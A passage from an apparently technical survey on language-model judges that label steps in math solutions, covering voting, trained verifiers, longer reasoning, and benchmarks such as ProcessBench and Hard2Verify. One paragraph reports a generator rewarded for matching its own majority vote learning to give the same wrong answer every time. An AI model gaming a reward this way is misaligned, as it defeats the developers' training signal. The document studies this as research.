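|---|---|
| Entropy of the verdicts | 0.680 |
| How much the texts of the chains differ | 0.661 |
| Random numbers | 0.521 |
| The model's own estimate that its verdict is right | 0.329 |

Disagreement therefore carries some information, but not much. Its lead over the second measure is within the variation between repeated runs. The last row is worse than random, so on these steps the judge tended to express more confidence in its wrong labels than in its right ones. The judge was also weak. It labelled 78.6% of the steps correctly, while accepting every step would have been right 88.8% of the time, because only 129 steps contained an error. Disagreement might be a better or worse measure with a judge trained for the task.

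Shared mistakes limit any measure of this kind. In the invented example, the entropy is highest for the middle group, where the chains are split and voting already helps. A step on which 98% of chains give the same wrong label would look almost as safe as one on which 98% are right. The 29 missing steps that the model overlooked in all five calls would have shown no disagreement. A developer can use disagreement to decide which steps need more chains or a human check, but a label can still be wrong when the chains agree.

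### Training a judge on the result of a vote

Voting is expensive if the developer has to repeat it for every new solution. *ScalePRM*, from December 2025, applies it to the training data instead. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B verified them without seeing the known answers. The experiment compares several ways of getting one good verification for each solution:

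- **Voting by outcome:** Qwen3-32B verifies the solution 16 times. The majority of the final verdicts wins, and one of the verifications with that verdict, picked at random, becomes the training example.
- **Voting by step:** the 16 verifications vote on every step, and the example is one that agrees with the majority on all of them.
- **Critique of the critique:** Qwen3-32B verifies the solution once, looks for mistakes in its own verification, and then writes a corrected version.
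- **Voting by outcome, then a critique:** Qwen3-32B criticises and corrects the verification that the vote selected.

The two kinds of vote can select different verifications. Suppose step 3 is the first wrong step, and 12 of the 16 verifications reject the solution, 11 because of step 3 and one because of step 5. Voting by outcome could select the one that rejects it because of step 5, while voting by step could not. If instead seven mark only step 3 as wrong and five mark only step 5, no step has a majority against it, so voting by step accepts the solution even though most of the verifications reject it.

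The table gives the ProcessBench scores of the 14-billion-parameter judges trained on each method's examples. It also lists how many calls each method makes to Qwen3-32B for one solution.

| Source of the training examples | Calls | Judge that writes only verdicts | Judge that also writes reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verification | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique of the critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
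| Voting by outcome | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Voting by outcome, then a critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Voting by step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One verification with the known answer | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting by step scored highest for both judges, but its lead over voting by outcome is small and uneven. For the judge that writes only verdicts, it was ahead on GSM8K and Omni-MATH, level on MATH, and 2.1 points behind on OlympiadBench. Voting also used more than five times as many calls as critiques, so the two weren't compared at equal compute. A critique added about 2 points with two extra calls, which may suit a developer with little compute better. After a vote, a critique no longer helped reliably, raising one judge's score by 0.3 points and lowering the other's by 1.3.

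The *ScalePRM* team also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the model's labels. Single verifications matched the team's labels on 76% of the steps, and voting by step matched them on 89%. This is the most direct evidence here that voting improves step labels, although the sample is small and was labelled by the people who proposed the method.

The verifier doesn't need to be larger than the judge it trains. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was used both as the verifier and as the base model for the judge, its score rose from 52.2 with prompting alone to 61.8 after training on single verifications, and to 65.1 with voting by step. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model on its own verifications, and voting added 3.3 points.

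Votes proved less safe as a direct reward. In one experiment, a generator wrote 16 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer. At first it improved about as fast as a generator rewarded for matching the known answers. After 150 training steps its performance collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The votes came from the generator's own solutions, so training could make their mistakes agree. The generator has no influence on the votes when they are used only as training data for a separate judge.

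*ScalePRM* leaves open whether one chain from the trained judge is as good as the vote it learned from, because it gives no ProcessBench score for Qwen3-32B, with either one verification or 16. The 89% agreement can't replace that score, because it counts single steps in other solutions, while ProcessBench requires the exact position of the first error. A judge trained on voted examples does beat one trained on single verifications, by 3.6 points without written reasons and 5.9 with them, while using no more compute when it judges. Some of the benefit of voting therefore carries over into a single pass. Measuring how much would require running Qwen3-32B's 16-way vote and the trained judge on the same solutions.

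## Whether a longer verification keeps improving the label

Voting spends extra computation on more chains, and its gains run out when the chains share their mistakes. A developer could spend it on a longer chain instead. Reasoning models often solve harder problems when they write more, so one might expect a judge to label steps more accurately when it writes more. But the research on judges uses "longer" for four different things:

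- Some chains happen to run longer than others, although the judge and the prompt are the same.
- Software can force a judge to continue after it has finished its check.
- The user can choose a higher reasoning setting, at which the model writes more before it answers.
- The user can make more calls, such as one for each step, and count the tokens from all of them together.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning, or raising its reasoning setting, lengthens a chain on purpose. When a chain runs long without either, whatever made it long may also have made it wrong. Making more calls to the model increases the total length of the verification even if no single chain gets longer.

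### Chains that happen to run long

The 14-billion-parameter judge that Khalifa and colleagues prompted was mostly accurate in short chains, while the lengths of its inaccurate chains peaked just below 8,000 tokens. The same pattern could appear even if extra length helped, so it doesn't establish that longer checks are worse.

One reason is difficulty. Suppose a judge checks 100 easy solutions and 100 hard ones. For the easy solutions, it writes 80 short chains, 90% of them right, and 20 long chains, 95% of them right. For the hard solutions, it writes 20 short chains, 50% of them right, and 80 long chains, 60% of them right. Long chains are right more often in both groups, but over all 200 solutions, 82% of the short chains are right and only 67% of the long ones, because most of the long chains are about hard solutions. The number of steps in a solution has a similar effect, since a solution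 with more steps takes longer to check and gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

Looping is another reason, since this judge sometimes repeated itself or ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues don't state its token limit, but if it was close to ThinkPRM's 8,192, the peak probably consists largely of chains that ended at the limit. Those chains are long because the judge failed to reach a verdict, so their length didn't cause the failure.

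Correcting for difficulty is hard because the length of a chain is a poor measure of difficulty. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models that solve problems, including two findings about length. Shojaee and colleagues found that models write more as problems get more complex, but past some point they write less, even when they have tokens left. Palod and colleagues found that length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. If judges behave the same way, a long chain may simply mean that the solution looked unfamiliar.

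A fairer comparison would sample many chains for the same solution, leave out those that reached the token limit, and check whether the longer ones are right more often. Even this wouldn't establish whether longer verification improves the label, since a chain can run long because the judge made an early error and kept trying to resolve it.

Fine-tuning the same model shortened its chains, mostly to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and made them more accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether the shorter length caused the gain in accuracy, because the training examples were short and also had the right verdict on every step.

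### Telling a judge to check again

Khalifa and colleagues also lengthened chains with a method called budget forcing, which adds a phrase prompting the judge to continue when it finishes its check. The first round was an ordinary verification, and the next three began with "Let me double check", "Let's verify again" and "Did I miss something?" The phrases differed because the judge tended to repeat its previous round when given the same phrase twice.

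Because longer verification takes a lot of computation, the ThinkPRM team tested it on only 200 solutions from the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. They compared ThinkPRM with an untrained judge built on the same model, using the same phrases for both. The untrained judge's F1 score dropped after 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM made better use of the extra tokens. At the same token budget, ThinkPRM led the untrained judge by 7.2 points. It also led the classifier PRM trained on all of PRM800K by 15 points. The scores seem to be for a single verdict on the whole solution, as in the team's other tests on ProcessBench, so they are weak evidence about the labels on individual steps.

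Two hundred solutions are few for a comparison of this kind. If a judge is right with probability p on each of n solutions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 200, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 74% to 86%. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of 4.0 points if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, so a lead of 7.2 points would have a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.0, which just includes zero.

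That calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both judges checked the same solutions and probably found many of the same ones hard. If exactly one of them was right on 20% of the solutions, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. But the reported scores are F1 scores, which vary more from sample to sample than accuracy does. They appear to measure how well a judge recognises sound solutions, and a typical sample of 200 from Omni-MATH contains only about 48 of those. At an F1 of about 85, the standard error of one score would be nearly 4 points. ThinkPRM was probably the better judge in this test, but its lead could be from very small to twice the reported size.

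ThinkPRM's 7.2-point lead with forced rechecks also compares two judges rather than two verification lengths. On all 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, without forced rechecks, ThinkPRM scored 85.7 and the untrained judge scored 67.8, or 76.6 with a better prompt. ThinkPRM therefore led by 17.9 or 9.1 points without rechecks, more than it did with them. Because the samples differ and the prompts may too, these figures don't show that rechecking narrowed the lead, but they give no reason to think that rechecking widened it. Comparing each judge's verdicts on the same solutions before and after a recheck would show whether length helped.

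The same caution applies to the drop in the untrained judge's score. If rechecking 200 verdicts made ten correct ones wrong and four wrong ones correct, accuracy would fall by 3 points. Even if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, 14 changes would split at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time.

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on short chains and deleted everything after the last verdict in each, including any reconsideration, so the training gave it no practice at rechecking. If it does handle long budgets better than the untrained judge, a likely reason is that it seldom falls into loops, so a request to continue usually follows a finished check. The untrained judge may have been asked to continue from confused reasoning.

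### Why rechecking can level off

A simple model shows how rechecking could help one judge and harm another. Let a be the share of labels that are right. Each recheck corrects a share c of the wrong labels and spoils a share s of the right ones, so the new accuracy is

a′ = a + c(1 − a) − s × a

Accuracy stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

a = c / (c + s)

If each recheck corrects 10% of the wrong labels and makes 2% of the right ones wrong, accuracy approaches a limit of 0.10 / 0.12, or about 83%, regardless of where it starts. Each recheck closes 12% of the remaining distance to the limit, whether accuracy is above or below it.

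| Accuracy at the start | After 1 recheck | After 3 rechecks | After 10 rechecks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| 75% | 76.0% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% |

The judge that starts with 90% of its labels right gets worse because it has nine times as many right labels as wrong ones, while a recheck is only five times as likely to fix a wrong label as to spoil a right one. To break even, it would have to correct 18% of its wrong labels at each recheck. A judge that starts at 95% would have to correct 38%.

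In this model, rechecking raises accuracy only if the judge can tell, at least some of the time, which of two conflicting verdicts is right. If the judge ignored its first verdict, wrote a fresh chain and adopted the new verdict, its average accuracy would stay the same, because the second chain is no better than the first. Voting doesn't require the judge to choose between conflicting verdicts, because it counts them all.

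Real rates would not stay constant. The first recheck probably corrects the most obvious mistakes and leaves harder ones for the next, so c falls and accuracy levels off sooner than in the table. A better judge may also spoil fewer right labels, so its accuracy need not fall. With constant rates, accuracy can only rise towards the limit or fall towards it. If a score first rises and then falls, as one might expect from a judge whose reasoning eventually goes wrong, the rates have changed.

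A flat curve may mean that the judge has reached its limit or that it rarely changes its verdicts. If c is 1% and s is 0.2%, the limit is still 83.3%, but three rechecks would move a judge from 75% to only 75.3%. Research on problem solving suggests that it is common for models to stick with their answers. Hu and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found that models reflecting on an answer mostly confirm it, though training on chains that contain such reflection did make the first answer more accurate. Other studies in the survey disagree about how useful reflection is. If the untrained judge had only confirmed its verdicts, its score would have stayed level, so the drop, if real, means that it changed some verdicts for the worse or stopped giving readable ones.

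The wording of the request may affect judgments of faulty and sound solutions differently. "Did I miss something?" encourages the judge to look for another objection. If each recheck led it to withdraw its approval from 5% of the sound solutions it had accepted, three rechecks would reduce its accuracy on sound solutions from 85% to 73%, though it might also find more real errors. A single score for each token budget gives only the net result, but a developer who recorded every verdict after every round could measure c and s separately for faulty and sound solutions and would know when to stop.

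### Rechecks or more chains

Khalifa and colleagues also compared forced rechecks (sequential scaling) with independent chains (parallel scaling) at the same budget. They either averaged the scores from two or four separate ThinkPRM chains about a solution, or had ThinkPRM check the solution for two or four rounds in one chain. Each chain or round could have up to 8,192 tokens. They tested both methods with best-of-N selection on 100 problems from MATH-500, using solutions by Qwen2.5-14B. Neither method had a clear advantage, though separate chains seemed slightly better when there were eight solutions to choose from.

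This test could easily have missed a real difference. With 100 problems, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The test also scored only final answers, which it chose by adding up the judge's scores for all the solutions that reached the same answer, so a more accurate score for one solution often doesn't change which answer is chosen. The budgets had the same number of rounds and the same token limit, but the number of tokens written may have differed, since a recheck may be shorter than a full verification.

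There may also have been little room for improvement. In another test on the same problems, averaging four chains improved answer selection, but averaging eight did about as well as averaging four. If both methods had reached the point where more checking no longer helped, they would select answers about equally well even if one labeled steps more accurately.

If accuracy is equal, separate chains are more practical because they can run at the same time, while each recheck has to wait for the previous one. Four rounds at the full limit also add almost 33,000 tokens of the judge's own text to its context.

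### Higher reasoning settings

Longer chains show the clearest gains on Hard2Verify, the benchmark of olympiad solutions. Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-5 and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, as judges at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The judges labelled every step, so this experiment, unlike the one with forced rechecks, measures step labels directly. The table gives balanced F1. GPT-5's low score is calculated from the gain Pandit and colleagues report, which is 12.3% of that score.

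| Judge | Low setting | High setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 | 11.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 | About 76.4 | 85.8 | About 9.4 |

The higher setting probably helped mainly by reducing missed errors. At the high setting, gpt-oss-20B accepted 93.1% of the correct steps and caught 57.3% of the wrong ones. If it accepted correct steps just as often at the low setting, where it scored 59.7, it caught only about 44% of the wrong ones there. By the same calculation, the share of wrong steps caught rose from about 46% to 62% for gpt-oss-120B and from about 64% to 79% for GPT-5.

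Gains of this size in all three judges are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the number of separate errors the judges found may have risen less than these percentages suggest. Hard2Verify counts every step that rests on an earlier error as wrong, and its 780 wrong steps come from only 158 faulty solutions. A judge that detects one early error can therefore get several more labels right.

For the two open-weight models, the reasoning setting mattered more than size. The smaller model at the high setting beat gpt-oss-120B at the low setting by 9.5 points, although gpt-oss-120B has about six times as many parameters. More reasoning did not make up for the difference between model families, however, since gpt-oss-120B at its high setting still scored slightly below GPT-5 at its low setting.

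A reasoning setting may change more than the length of a chain. Developers train models to respond to the setting, and a model may learn to work differently at the high one, for example by testing special cases that it would skip at the low one. To isolate length, a researcher could stop the high-setting chains at the typical length of low-setting ones and ask for the labels at that point. The experiment also can't show where the gains would end, because there are only three settings. At a still higher setting, a judge might keep improving, level off or start changing correct labels to wrong ones.

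#### Why voting didn't match the high setting

Pandit and colleagues then tried to match the high setting's score by voting at the low one. They sampled 32 verifications of each solution from gpt-oss-20B at the low setting, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and gave each step the majority label. They repeated the draw ten times for each number of votes. The score stayed close to that of a single low-setting verification, more than 11 points below the high setting.

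They didn't match the two methods by tokens. But the largest votes gained almost nothing, and they used at least as many tokens as one high-setting verification unless the judge writes more than 16 times as much at the high setting.

Their explanation is that checking steps is inherently sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several "rushed" judgments. The claim that checking is inherently sequential fits poorly with results on ProcessBench, where voting raised GenPRM's score by 5 to 6 points on the same kind of task. Checking each step in a separate call also worked well there, even though it breaks up the sequence of checks.

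Mistakes shared across chains are a better explanation. If gpt-oss-20B catches about 44% of the wrong steps at the low setting, it probably misses many of them in most chains. Voting makes the labels on those steps worse, which could cancel the gain on the steps that it usually gets right. A higher setting can help where voting can't, because it can raise the chance that a single chain finds the error. If the judge has to work through a case to find the error, every chain that stops too soon will miss it.

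This may also explain why a higher setting helped more clearly than forced rechecks did. At a higher setting, the judge does the extra work before it reaches a conclusion. A forced recheck starts after the judge has reached one, with its argument for that conclusion already in the context. The two experiments also used different models, solutions and scores, so they don't establish this explanation. A direct test would compare one model's high setting with its low setting plus enough rechecks to reach the same length.

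### More calls counted as more reasoning

Kim and colleagues make the broadest claim for longer verification in the abstract of *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, where they report that performance "improves monotonically with the number of reasoning tokens generated". In their main experiments on ProcessBench, however, the extra tokens come from checking each step in a separate call and from voting. None of these comparisons lets each chain run longer while keeping the number of calls fixed. A summary table in the paper lists using a reasoning model to check steps as "sequential" scaling, although the calls for different steps can run in parallel.

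The average scores fit the claim if one orders the methods by number of calls. But the number of tokens can't be all that matters, because Kim and colleagues found that a separate call for each step beat eight votes with a similar amount of compute.

The improvement isn't steady across the benchmark either. As the voting tables showed, one 32-billion-parameter judge did worse on grade-school problems with more calls, until it combined separate calls with voting. In best-of-8, the same judge picked right answers 51.1% of the time when it checked each whole solution in one call, and 50.3% when it checked about ten steps in separate calls. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the same small difference. Adding the two scores together worked best, at 52.0% for the larger judge, which suggests that the calls help partly because they differ, as well as because there are more of them.

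The paper contains one comparison between short and long chains. With a single call on ProcessBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 75.5, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model of the same size and family, scored 45.0. The reasoning model's training taught it to write longer chains, but also to test results and back up when something fails. The 30-point difference is evidence for using reasoning models as judges, but it doesn't show that the same reasoning model would label steps better with chains twice as long.

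A researcher could test this fairly simply by giving the judge one step per call, as Kim and colleagues do, and limiting its reasoning to 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens before asking for the verdict. If accuracy kept rising as the limit increased, their claim would hold for longer chains as well as for more calls.

### Whether the 32-billion-parameter judges share a limit

Four judges with 32 billion parameters score nearly the same on ProcessBench when they get a lot of computation. QwQ-32B, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B use separate calls and eight votes, and GenPRM-32B uses eight runs. With one chain, their scores ranged from 50.9 to 77.6. OpenAI's o1-mini scores well above all four without voting.

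| Part of ProcessBench | The four 32B judges | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.0–86.8 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 85.4–86.3 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.9–79.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 78.0–80.3 | 82.4 |
| Average | 82.0–82.8 | 87.9 |

o1-mini scored 87.9, so mislabelled or disputed steps in the benchmark can't explain why the four judges stop improving near 83. Label errors may still limit scores somewhere above 87.9.

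The four judges may agree because they share a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and differ mainly in their later training. If the base model lacks some piece of mathematics and later training didn't supply it, all four will tend to miss errors that depend on it. More chains from the same judge wouldn't help, but a judge from another model family might find those errors.

Some of the results fit this explanation badly. The gap to o1-mini should be widest on the hardest mathematics, but the best of the four is only 2.1 points behind on Omni-MATH and 6.4 points behind on GSM8K. A model of this size can solve almost all grade-school problems, so missing knowledge is an unlikely reason for failing to check them. The judges may be careless with easy steps, or may mark as errors some steps that the annotators accepted.

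The results for smaller judges also show that the base model alone doesn't determine the final score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 73.7 when prompted, with about 60 calls per solution. Training the same model on verifications produced GenPRM-7B, which scored 80.5 with eight runs, almost 7 points more with fewer calls. At 32 billion parameters, GenPRM's training brought no such advantage over the best prompted judge. Both sizes of GenPRM were trained on chains written by QwQ-32B, which scored 82.0 with voting and separate calls, so the teacher might limit their scores as much as the base model does.

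The judges also may not have reached a limit. Adding eight votes to the separate calls still raised QwQ-32B's score by 2.7 points, and 16 or 32 votes might raise it further. The scores may agree partly because the experiments stopped at eight votes.

The judges' individual verdicts could show which explanation is right, but their averages can't. If the four judges misjudge the same solutions, and o1-mini judges those correctly, they probably share a weakness from their base model or later training. If they misjudge different solutions, a vote among the four should score well above 82.8. Adding a different judge would then be a better use of computation than adding another chain from the same judge.

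## Verifying proofs written by stronger models

The 32-billion-parameter judges scored near 83 on solutions by older open models. Most judges do much worse on Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. At finding the first error, the classifier PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, dropped from 58.0 to 2.5.

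Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges, running every reasoning model at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows eleven of the judges, with balanced F1 in the last three columns.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Step labels | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
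| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1% | 57.3% | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 68.1 | 81.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9% | 36.0% | 51.8 | 63.2 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
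| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The classifier's score comes from a smaller sample than the others. Its percentages are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, 18 sound and 82 faulty, probably because Pandit and colleagues had used the other 100 to choose its threshold for calling a step wrong. The drop is still too large to be due to chance. The classifier named the right step in only 28% of the faulty solutions, so it would have scored 44 even if it had accepted every sound one.

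Stronger generators may not be the only cause of the lower scores. Hard2Verify also has harder problems and stricter labelling rules, so a judge trained on looser labels can lose points even if it is good at mathematics.

### Judges that approve almost everything

The share of correct steps accepted hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while the share of wrong steps caught falls from 79% to 10%. The weak judges fail because they mark nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B gives the right label to about 61% of all steps, only about 3 points more than if it approved every step.

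Balanced F1 exposes the problem. With a for the accuracy on wrong steps and b for the accuracy on correct ones,

2ab / (a + b) = 2a × b / (a + b) < 2a

because b / (a + b) is less than 1. The score therefore stays below twice the share of wrong steps caught, however many correct steps the judge accepts. Llama-3.3-70B catches 10.1% of the wrong steps, so it can't reach 20.3. On the first-error task, it named the right step in only 2 of 158 faulty solutions. A judge like this would gain from being stricter, even at the cost of false alarms. If it caught 30% of the wrong steps and accepted only 80% of the correct ones, its score for step labels would rise from 18.4 to 43.6.

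Strictness is hard to set by prompting alone. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that prompts optimised for one benchmark don't transfer well to another. Adjusting the internal activations of two small Qwen3 judges raised their scores on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify more than better prompts did.

Many of the missed errors are gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation between polynomials holds at a single point and then treated the two sides as identical. (x and x² are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials.) ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of the judges roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and they suggest that a judge needs some of that ability to find errors at all.

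### Finding where a proof first goes wrong

GPT-5 scores 16 points lower on finding the first error than on labeling steps, and gpt-oss-120B scores 14 points lower. Part of the difference arises because one wrong label can be enough to miss the first error. If a nine-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and the judge first flags an error at step 5, it labels eight of the nine steps correctly but misses the first error.

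The prompt also affects how well judges score. Pandit and colleagues first asked each judge to name the first wrong step. They then had it label every step instead, and took the first step labelled wrong as its answer. The second method raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Their explanation is that labelling every step makes a judge inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the judge is good enough.

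Even with the better method, judges often reject a faulty solution without finding where it first fails. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but the published scores imply that its first flag was on the right step in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it either flagged a sound step first or missed the first error and flagged a later step. The same calculation gives 62 such solutions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45 for gpt-oss-120B. The whole-solution scores count these rejections as successes, which is one reason they are so much higher.

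Some of these misplaced flags may come from a labelling convention. When a proof left out a case, the annotators marked its last step wrong, because no written step contained the omission. A judge that flagged the point where the case should have appeared would get no credit.

### When a model judges its own solutions

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's, while GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less. Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. This may reflect a bias towards its own reasoning, or Gemini's errors may be harder to find, since GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions.

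All three judges found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. Only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost everything and found few errors in the other two models' work.

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether verifying is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right as a generator with the share of those same steps it labelled correctly as a judge. The share labelled correctly was higher on nearly all problems, and they concluded that judges may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

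This comparison favours the judge. A judge that approved every step would be right on the steps that the generator got right, so its accuracy would equal the generator's without any checking. It scores higher than the generator if more of its flags are right than wrong. The result therefore shows that the flags are useful, but it is weak evidence that verifying takes less ability than generating. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that suggests the opposite. Luong and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when it graded olympiad proofs. That could still be well above chance, though, if the grade had to match on a scale with more than two values.

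### Separating hard problems from strong generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) varied the problems and the generators separately. It used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and judges, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions testing knowledge and logical reasoning. Each judge wrote a verification chain and then called the whole answer correct or incorrect. The study scored these verdicts against the known final answer, so a judge that rejected the pencil solution would be marked wrong. The results therefore measure accuracy on whole answers, not on individual steps.

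Judges accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but their ability to detect wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which leads them to reject a correct answer (a false alarm) when their own is wrong. An automatic check of GPT-4o's chains of thought found such a mistake in 39.1% of its false alarms on hard problems.

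The strength of the generator mainly affected whether judges detected errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so harder problems can't explain this fall. Weak generators more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer.

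A stronger model was not always a much better judge. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged answers with a balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracies on correct and incorrect answers) of about 70%. The difference in error detection between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the models generating the answers got stronger.

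Most of these judges wrote short chains. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with long chains, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Like the earlier judges, these accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors by stronger generators, though the decline seems to have been less steep. Unlike the earlier judges, they also detected errors better on easier problems. A likely reason is that a long chain lets the judge solve an easy problem reliably and notice when its answer differs from the generator's. If so, the benefit may not extend to proofs, which have no short answer to compare.

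A judge's accuracy score means little unless the reader also knows the judge's reasoning budget and the strength of the generator. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of correct answers from either generator, the detection rates above would give it a balanced F1 of 79 on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 29 on answers by Qwen3-32B, with the same prompt. On Hard2Verify, raising the reasoning setting from low to high added 9 to 13 points with the generators unchanged. GenPRM's 80.5 on ProcessBench comes from eight runs on solutions by older Qwen and Llama models, so it is a poor guide to how GenPRM would do on proofs by GPT-5.

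### What 2026 models have changed

The top score for step labels on Hard2Verify has barely changed. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the benchmark's own prompt in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. The benchmark's solutions still come from 2025 models, so GPT-5.4 might do worse on proofs written by models as strong as itself.

For their other tests, Wang and colleagues used a longer prompt that tells the judge to quote each error and leave out any objection it can't make specific. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 69.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the original tests. The longer prompt may explain much of this drop, since gpt-oss-120B also scored lower than before, by about 5 points in its best run and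 at least 9 in another. Even with the longer prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4. Missed errors remain the main weakness of Claude Opus 4.6, which caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

Combining several checks has improved scores more clearly than using newer models has. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B that debated their findings scored 82.3, which was 13 points above the best single run. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below debate across the groups of judges that Wang and colleagues tested, because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same steps. Simply keeping every step that any judge flagged gave most of the benefit of debate.

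Flagging a step if any run flags it catches errors that most runs miss, but it also keeps every run's false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify this way, with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini. They also had the model rewrite each proof as separate modules, state each module's premises and conclusion, and check the modules one at a time. This found about as many errors with 28% fewer false alarms.

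Smaller models show the same leniency when they check whole proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs graded by experts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. On average, the smaller models missed errors more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini by 13.3 percentage points, while false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Some smaller models repeated the proof's flawed argument and approved it. Others supplied a missing argument themselves and overlooked that the proof lacked it.

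Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit with a prompt that asks the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair isn't trivial. With twelve such specialised prompts combined, gpt-oss-120B found all but a few of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. However, a strict step-by-step prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3 points, mainly because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

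Proofs are easier to verify with a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, when judges have one, the best cheap open-weight models agree with human pass or fail grades about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. New research problems have no reference solution.

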